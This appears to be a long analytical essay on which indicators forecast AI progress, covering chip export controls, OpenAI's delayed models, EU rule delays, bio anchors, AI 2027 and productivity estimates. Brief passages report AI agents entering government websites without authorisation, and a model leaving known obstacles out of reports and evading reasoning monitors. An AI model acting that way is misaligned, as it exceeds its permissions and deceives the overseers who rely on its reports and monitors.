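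The entry-level share of job postings is better evidence, because it fell in industries that use AI heavily and hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Interest rates rose for every industry, so they could explain this difference only if industries that use AI heavily were also more sensitive to them. Technology companies may have been more sensitive, because they hired heavily during the pandemic. AI probably accounts for some of the missing entry-level jobs, but nobody has reliably estimated how many.

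RAISE US has a stake in the answer. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that the group has more than $500 million for education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

Call-centre employment could offer a narrower test than white-collar employment as a whole. Call centres should need little reorganisation, because their work is already divided into separate conversations, some of which firms can give to a chatbot. If agents do let firms avoid reorganising, job losses should appear first in such work, well before they are visible in national employment.

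## Do laws, government policy and company rules lead AI progress or follow it?

A call centre can hand its conversations to a chatbot only if someone has built and released a capable model and the law allows the use. Rules can affect whether a model is built, released or used, and a rule that is useful for predicting one of these outcomes may be useless for predicting another.

| What the rule acts on | Case | Target it can lead | Target it hardly affects |
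|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | American export controls on AI chips | China's computing capacity, and then the capability of Chinese models | Use of models that already exist |
| Releases | OpenAI's safety standards | The date when customers get a model | What the company already has internally |
| Uses | European duties for high-risk AI | Adoption in fields such as hiring and credit | Capability of the leading models |

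### Chip controls and Chinese models

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. If the controls were a strong leading indicator of capability, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as American labs moved to newer chips.

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. These figures predate Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 ranked third on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

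Other measures make the gap look much smaller or much larger. Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index, but a percentage means little on a scale without a natural zero. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights were about eight points behind the best closed ones in early 2026, which is 5% of a score of 160 but amounted to four months of progress.

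Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a test of hacking ability by American and British government institutes, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. This gap may not have lasted. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot's next model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

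None of these comparisons shows how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. Epoch AI's series starts after the first controls, so it has no data from before them. The controls are also only one reason Chinese labs lack computing power. Chan, who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, blamed limited capital as well.

Whitfill and colleagues' work on compute slowdowns allows a rough estimate. With their exponent of 0.454 and a time horizon that doubles every seven months, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 4.6-fold shortage of training compute. If lack of money alone would have left Chinese labs with half as much compute as their American rivals, that would explain about three months of the lag, and the controls could explain the other four.

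This calculation assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms and data. It also leaves out distillation, which could keep a Chinese lab close to the frontier with far less compute. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation.

The controls might have slowed the development of Chinese models while speeding up their use. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes China as partly constrained by the controls and organised around open models and rapid deployment. The shortage of chips may have encouraged that strategy, but China also has other reasons to favour deployment, including long-standing state support.

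Export controls also respond to AI progress. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had previously allowed. By July 2026, China's advances had put American policy at a crossroads, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). A forecaster who finds a correlation between the controls and the gap between American and Chinese models can't assume the controls came first.

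### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 show how much warning a company's own rules can give. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in its coming Astra model and was slowing its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

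Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that some AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. It then paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

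OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). The safety document for the next version, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), is dated 17 November, so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra model than OpenAI had planned. Epoch AI's capability index has recently risen by 14 points a year. At that rate, seven weeks of progress is less than two points, which is within the margin of error for a single model. The cancellation therefore hardly affects forecasts of capability in 2030, although it mattered for forecasts of October's releases.

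It is also unclear how much safer the later model was. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But the later model more often left known obstacles out of reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground on alignment, because more capable models are harder to align and make the tests less trustworthy.

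OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which led to stronger safeguards and a short delay before release. In August, a forecaster might reasonably have expected such a rating to keep a model off the market for a long time.

The training pause could have affected capability, since a company that stops training a model cannot improve it. However, OpenAI gave a condition for resuming but no date, so outsiders could not work out the lead time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety measures during research and internal use as well as after release. Delays at those earlier stages may never become public.

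### European duties that moved

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. Companies that provide AI systems for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing people's credit, will have to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

| Type of high-risk AI | Original start | New start | Delay |
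|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The National Law Review reported that the amendment behind the delay, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the first duties would have started. A forecaster who relied on the dates in the 2024 law would have been wrong about both. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, so anyone following the amendment had much more than six days' notice.

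Nobody can yet measure how the duties affect adoption, because they have not started. They may already be having some effect, since a company that designs hiring software in 2026 expects to sell it for several years. It is also unclear whether the duties will raise or lower adoption. Compliance costs could discourage companies from using AI, but Bengio and colleagues point out that misuse and malfunctions can also slow adoption by reducing trust. If the duties prevent enough of these failures, they could eventually increase use.

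### Do announced rules predict conduct?

An announced rule changes conduct only if it takes effect and companies then do something they would not have done anyway. A simple estimate is

expected change = chance that the rule takes effect × (share complying with it − share who would have done the same without it)

Suppose that 30% of AI companies would hire an outside auditor anyway. A law would raise this to 80%, but has a 60% chance of starting on time. The expected increase from the law is 0.6 × 50, or 30 percentage points. A voluntary pledge that starts immediately and raises the share to 45% would add 15 points. The law has the larger expected effect as long as its chance of starting on time is above 30%.

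OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says its terms were that the companies would press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

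The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect, and aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check its compliance |

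These deadlines offer an early test of whether the accord predicts what companies will do, but they are easy to meet. A company could hire an auditor by New Year's Eve and give it very little access, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is only to "aim" for a meeting. An audit that led a company to change or delay a model would be much stronger evidence.

Earlier American policy gives another reason for caution. In July 2024 the White House (2024) announced that federal agencies had completed every action due within 270 days of President Biden's executive order on AI. Anyone who scored the policy by deadlines met would have given it the highest possible score, but Trump revoked the order less than six months later. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct.

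Laws are harder to abandon than executive orders or pledges, and regulators or courts can enforce them. Companies that break Europe's duties for high-risk AI systems will face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But legislators can still postpone laws, as Europe did, and laws usually take much longer to produce results. The accord's first deadlines fall about three months after its signing, while the first of those high-risk duties will start more than three years after the AI Act came into force.

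The November 2026 elections made binding American law on AI more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer, judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses. So the elections are an early sign of hearings and bills, but weaker evidence of what the law will require AI companies to do in 2027.

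*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants such a law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. That would go well beyond the accord's requirement to hire an auditor. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

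### Measuring what governments do

Counting bills is the easiest way to measure government activity, but most bills never become law, and a new law can loosen the rules. Europe's Digital Omnibus would add one to a count of AI laws even though it delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems. A US federal law that overrode state rules would also add one, while possibly removing dozens of restrictions.

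Measures of what governments actually do are more informative, though each has its own flaw.

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and laws | Political attention | Counts delays and repeals as activity |
| Deadlines met | Whether officials carry out a plan | A new government can cancel the plan |
| Budget and staff | Capacity to test models and inspect companies | Does not show skill or legal power |
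| Time taken to test a new model | How quickly officials can respond | A quick test may be shallow |
| Enforcement | Whether breaking a rule has consequences | Few cases may mean good compliance or neglect |

Kimi K3 is an example of how quickly governments can respond to a new model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, one week after Moonshot announced the model. The UK and US governments already had staff and a suitable test, which a count of laws would not have shown. But the assessment was preliminary and covered only one kind of risk, and a fast test does not mean that a government can act on the result.

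Some organisations combine measures like these into indexes. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes a Government AI Readiness Index that also includes the technology sector and data. Both compare countries' readiness but don't forecast when AI will change their economies.

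A researcher could test whether an index is a leading indicator by checking whether its scores in one year predicted AI adoption, or how well countries handled job losses, several years later. The test would have to control for income, because rich countries tend to have better infrastructure and more capable governments, and they would probably adopt AI sooner even if the index measured nothing useful beyond income. The test could draw on more than a hundred countries, whereas the AI boom is a single episode. However, the countries' results would not be fully independent, because many of them use the same models.

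### Why institutions might still matter most

The best argument for tracking institutions is that the same technology can have very different effects. Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices made by its builders and by the societies that govern it. Two countries can buy access to the same model on the same day, so a capability index cannot explain why one uses it more or suffers more harm. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Income and internet access must account for much of this difference, but schools, regulators and employers may also contribute.

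Mowshowitz partly agrees, because he thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He doubts that good management will be enough for much more capable ones, and notes that Amodei has to believe it can be, because Anthropic's strategy depends on that. If Mowshowitz is right, institutions may explain outcomes well now but much less well as systems become more capable, which would make today's record a poor guide.

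Institutions are also hard to use for early warnings because they often react to events. OpenAI paused training after its agents exceeded their instructions, and the White House accord's deadlines came after that. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the planned controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Governments have a reason to wait. Bengio and colleagues explain that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, though waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

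Incidents may therefore help people forecast rules earlier than speeches or draft bills do. But they are more useful for predicting whether a company or government will respond than how it will respond. In August and September 2026, OpenAI's safety concerns were followed by a slower release, a pause in training and a withheld model, but by mid-November the company was selling a stronger model.

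## Which indicators have forecast AI correctly so far?

Forecasts based on hardware go back nearly forty years, and some of their deadlines have passed, but forecasts based on laws and company rules are too recent to have much of a record.

### Brain-sized computers

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10^13 operations per second to match the human brain. He estimated the computing needed to do the retina's job, then scaled up to the whole brain. He extended the trend in computing per dollar and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030. Ten years later he raised his estimate to 10^14 and expected affordable machines to reach it in the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the requirement at 10^16. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about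 2020 and predicted human-level AI for 2029.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that computing equivalent to one H100 cost about $25,000 in 2025. An H100 performs 10^15 operations per second, so $1,000 bought 4 × 10^13 operations per second. That was four times Moravec's first figure, five years before his date, and within a factor of three of his second figure. But it was only 1/250 of what Kurzweil had expected by 2020. Even this comparison is generous to Kurzweil, because AI chips reach such speeds only with low-precision arithmetic.

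Moravec's hardware forecast was good, but it did not predict intelligence. In 2008 IBM built Roadrunner, a supercomputer that cost about $100 million and could perform 10^15 operations per second, a hundred times his original requirement, but nobody knew how to program it to think like a person. Moravec had estimated the computing needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more. OpenAI used roughly 10^23 operations to train GPT-3. A machine performing Moravec's 10^13 operations per second would have needed about 300 years to do that.

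Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 may still prove right, even though hardware has fallen behind his schedule and the leading developers took a different route to the software. He expected researchers to get much of it by scanning and reverse-engineering the brain, but AI companies trained models on text instead.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive from the compute needed to train it. Her model compares the FLOP required for training with the FLOP a developer could afford in each future year.

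She based the requirement on several comparisons with biology, known as anchors. Some started from the computing a human brain does and adjusted for the length of the tasks an AI would have to learn. Another added up the computing in all animals' brains over the course of evolution. For the affordable amount, she multiplied three quantities:

affordable compute = spending on one training run × FLOP per dollar × improvement in algorithms since 2020

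*Transformative AI and Compute* lists Cotra's assumptions. FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Spending on one training run could rise from about $1 million to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. All three trends would eventually level off. Because the compute requirement was uncertain, the model produced a probability for each year, and Cotra's median was about 2050.

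Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later measurements compiled by John Crox. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. But algorithms improved about threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold she expected, and effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold.

Suppose that transformative AI needs 10^12 times the effective compute of GPT-3. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year from 2020, it would reach that level in about 22 years, in 2042. At 10.7-fold a year, it would get there in 2032. An error in the estimated requirement matters much less, because it doesn't compound every year as an error in the growth rate does. If the requirement were a thousand times too high, the forecast date would be five years too late at the slower growth rate and three years too late at the faster one.

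Cotra took her figure for algorithms mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She then assumed slower progress, partly because researchers cannot directly optimise the training of a system that nobody has built. This adjustment explains about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, and the choice of image recognition explains the rest. She wrote in the report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

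| Forecast | Median date |
|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | About 2050 |
| Cotra's revision, 2022 | 2040 |
| Davidson's version, 2023, which lets AI speed up research | 2043 |
| Crox's recalculation of Davidson's version, 2025 | 2030 |

The recalculated date makes the model look very good, perhaps better than it is. Researchers still disagree about how fast algorithms improve, and Patel and Han's experiments imply only 1.9-fold a year, which would make the date in the simple example 2034. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also suspects that social pressure influenced the result. If Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date seemed reasonable again.

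Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, objected to the whole method. He thought averaging guesses about a process nobody understood could not produce a good estimate. He also expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten responds that no such shift has happened, and that the extreme anchors hardly affected the result because the high and low ones cancelled out.

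*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disagrees on both points. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for more than 90% of the computing in the evolutionary anchor, and it is hard to see what they have to do with human intelligence. The essay argues that if a method produces a number like that, its other numbers are suspect too. It also counts using extra compute during inference as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

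Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. But inference can't explain most of Cotra's error, because reasoning models arrived only in 2024 and the gap in algorithmic progress had been growing since 2020. Yudkowsky also offered no rival model whose inputs anyone could check in the same way.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, used the crowd-forecasting platform Hypermind to commission forecasts of the best scores on several benchmarks. The table gives the results for MMLU and for MATH, a set of competition problems. The 2022 figures come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and the 2023 figures from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

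| Benchmark and deadline | Forecast made in | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% |

The MATH forecast was far too low, and nearly all of the error came from one model, Google's Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50% around the deadline. Had Google published it a few weeks later, the same forecast would have been slightly too high. The forecasting software also limited how wide a range people could enter, but a participant who commented on *AI forecasting one year in* was 90% sure that the result would have exceeded their range even without this limit.

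Steinhardt registered forecasts in July 2022 and did much better. The 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He also wrote down his reasons, which is rarer and more useful than recording the numbers alone. He listed specific improvements that he could easily imagine adding 14 points on MATH, and the actual gain was about 18 points. Most of those improvements did contribute, although he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data.

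A larger test began in 2022, when 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions with known answers. For the AI questions, the institute gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

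| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes are far from independent, because better language models improved all four results. It is therefore fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake about language models, and that the superforecasters' mistake was larger. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000, and the experts' at one in 500.

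The superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about two other technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

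Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the formula. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such formulas. Even so, expert judgement mostly added nothing to the trend line in this tournament, and it has to add something to be worth collecting.

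Forecasters who know about past underestimates can still repeat them. In January 2026, Cotra forecast time horizons on software tasks for the year, but by early March her forecast already seemed clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, combines predictions about compute, capability, revenue and politics. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. It includes enough numbers for people to check its predictions against events.

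| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million delivered |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

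In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project scored its own scenario on the pace of progress, where 50% means that events are moving half as fast as the scenario predicted. The overall result was about 65%. The scenario's takeoff starts 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would start after 32 months, in late 2027.

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the higher figures suggest that the compute forecasts did better than the others. A possible exception is the size of training runs, because AI Futures Project thought, though it was very unsure, that no company had carried out one substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. Anthropic later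 said that its training compute was low, which fits that guess.

The prediction for the 80% time horizon had two scores. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

By August 2026, AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the overall pace of AI progress to 70–90% of the pace in its scenario. Some of this rise may have come from a change in grading, because the group dropped its old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one it had missed on SWE-bench. The political predictions did worse. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen, and the prediction for public concern had the largest numerical error. But the prediction that Chinese models would be six months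 behind was about right.

In February, the authors thought that AI's speed-up of research was well behind schedule. One of them, commenting on an outside review at Second Thoughts, said the score was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. The same author said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the first grading.

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the speed-up has since caught up with the forecast. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If algorithms normally supply 60% of progress, METR's estimate of AI's contribution implies that AI made algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate for the spring implies about 1.7 times. The forecast lies between these two estimates, but both estimates rest heavily on judgement and concern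 only one company.

An independent tracker, described in *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, sorts the predictions into categories such as "ahead", "behind" and "not yet testable". This avoids averaging things as different as chip sales and Chinese politics, but it cannot produce a revised date.

### Revenue, public opinion and jobs

Forecasters have predicted AI's test scores more accurately than its economic effects. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

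| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
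| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The starting figure for revenue was out of date. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast would have raised that to about $22 billion. The old figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

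People have also overestimated revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* sketched a path to annualised revenue of about $100 billion. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reports that even the highest estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion, and concludes that revenue is well behind his path.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's date.

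The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities in four areas. Respondents estimated a 60% chance that the rating would rise for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and only 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The question about persuasion couldn't be scored because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. A forecaster who relies on a company's ratings has to consider whether the company will keep publishing them.

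Forecasts of AI adoption have been most accurate over short periods, as with American firms' six-month plans to use AI. Forecasts that infer effects on jobs directly from AI's capabilities have been less accurate. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists is one example. Some of the tournament's economic questions, including labour force participation in OECD countries, will not have answers until 2030.

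### How far can anyone rank the indicators?

Hardware trends have predicted later hardware fairly well, from Moravec's computing per dollar to Dean's count of chips. The large errors came when forecasters used computing power to predict intelligence. Benchmark trends predicted progress well in 2025, but they failed with the arrival of Minerva in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated revenue by wide margins.

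These are mostly well-known forecasts, and people tend to forget the ones that failed, so a complete record is a better guide. The annual State of AI Report grades all of its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Even this record is hard to interpret without probabilities, because an obvious prediction counts as much as a surprising one.

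Luck could also produce much of the apparent difference between indicators. An indicator that is right half the time has a 31% chance of getting at least three out of four forecasts right. With five such indicators, there is an 85% chance that at least one will do that well, assuming their results are independent.

Sarma and colleagues doubted that short-term accuracy carries over to distant questions, and the 2022 tournament gives their doubt some support. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the rest of the century roughly as much as everyone else.

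## How much does the choice of indicator change a forecast?

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers two questions that sound nearly identical and got forecasts 69 years apart (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. They asked 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

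An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Slow deployment, the explanation Sarma and colleagues give, should not account for the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, because both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Grace and colleagues suggest other possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that nothing seriously disrupted science. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents more cautious. Nobody knows which explanation is right, but the gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

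The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each event. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second.

The survey's respondents also thought AI progress would have slowed most if the cost of computing had fallen only half as much over the previous decade, and least if researchers had put in half the effort or algorithms had improved half as much. But individual answers varied widely, so the survey only weakly supports tracking compute over the alternatives.

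### Tasks, adoption and savings

Forecasts of economic effects depend on capability and adoption together. A simple formula shows how:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those tasks where firms adopt it × cost saving

Suppose AI can do 40% of tasks and saves 25% of the cost of each. Productivity rises by 1% if firms adopt it for 10% of those tasks, and by 8% if they adopt it for 80%.

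A forecaster who tracks capability varies the first and last factors and usually holds adoption constant, while one who tracks adoption does the opposite.

| | Tasks AI can do | Adoption | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 10% | 25% | 1% |
| Only capability improves | 60% | 10% | 35% | 2.1% |
| Only adoption grows | 40% | 80% | 25% | 8% |
| Both change | 60% | 80% | 35% | 16.8% |

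Adding the two separate improvements to the starting point would give only 9.1%. The factors multiply, so each forecaster underestimates the result by more than the separate improvement from the factor they left out.

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used a formula of this kind to estimate that AI would raise American productivity by just 0.71% over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. He put the share of tasks exposed to AI at 19.9%, the saving in labour costs at 27% and labour's share of the cost of those tasks at 57%, which multiply to 3.1%. The result falls to 0.71% if firms find it profitable to automate only about 23% of the exposed tasks. The 27% came from early studies of call-centre and writing work, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

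*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) updated Acemoglu's estimate with an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. AI raised their base earnings per minute by 81%, and each year of model progress cut task time by another 8%. Extending that trend for five years gives a productivity boost of 175%. Merali replaced Acemoglu's 27% with this figure, assumed that automation would always be profitable, and got a productivity gain of about 20% over a decade.

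But the 175% is a gain in output per hour, and the formula needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 36% of the original time for the same work, a saving of 64%. With that correction the result is 7.2%, and if firms automate only 23% of the exposed tasks, it falls to 1.7%. Most of the difference between Merali and Acemoglu therefore comes from treating a productivity gain as a cost saving and from the assumption about how many tasks firms can profitably automate, although the newer models save considerably more time.

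The experiment also found that better models did not improve the quality of their users' work. When models worked alone on analytical tasks, ten times the training compute raised their grades by about half a point out of seven, and the best scored above 6. People who used the models scored about 4.3 on average, whichever model they had, and often made the best models' answers worse. An employer would have seen faster work with the newer models, but no better work unless it let the models work alone.

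Other estimates mostly fall between Acemoglu's and Merali's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will raise annual productivity growth by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, or about 5% to 14% over a decade. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects a gain of only 1.5% by 2035. At the high end, Anton Korinek has described an economy with AGI that grows by 18% a year.

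### A model driven by compute

The task formula cannot produce growth like Korinek's. If AI can do 40% of tasks, the largest possible gain is 40%, once, when adoption and savings both reach 100%. Some growth models give much larger results because they let AI add to the workforce, so that the economy does more work as well as cheaper work. *GATE* (2025), a technical paper by Epoch AI, describes one of these. The model works as a loop:

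1. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and algorithms.
2. The resulting effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, determines the share of tasks AI can do.
3. Part of the computing capacity runs "digital workers" on those tasks, alongside people and ordinary capital.
4. Output rises, and the economy invests some of it in more computing.

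In the second step, the share of tasks automated rises linearly with the logarithm of effective training compute. For example, if automation began at 10^26 effective FLOP and finished at 10^36, each tenfold increase would automate another 10% of tasks.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the world economy in the model can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. For growth above 30% a year, AI must be able to do roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. With the default settings, growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, far more than anyone invested.

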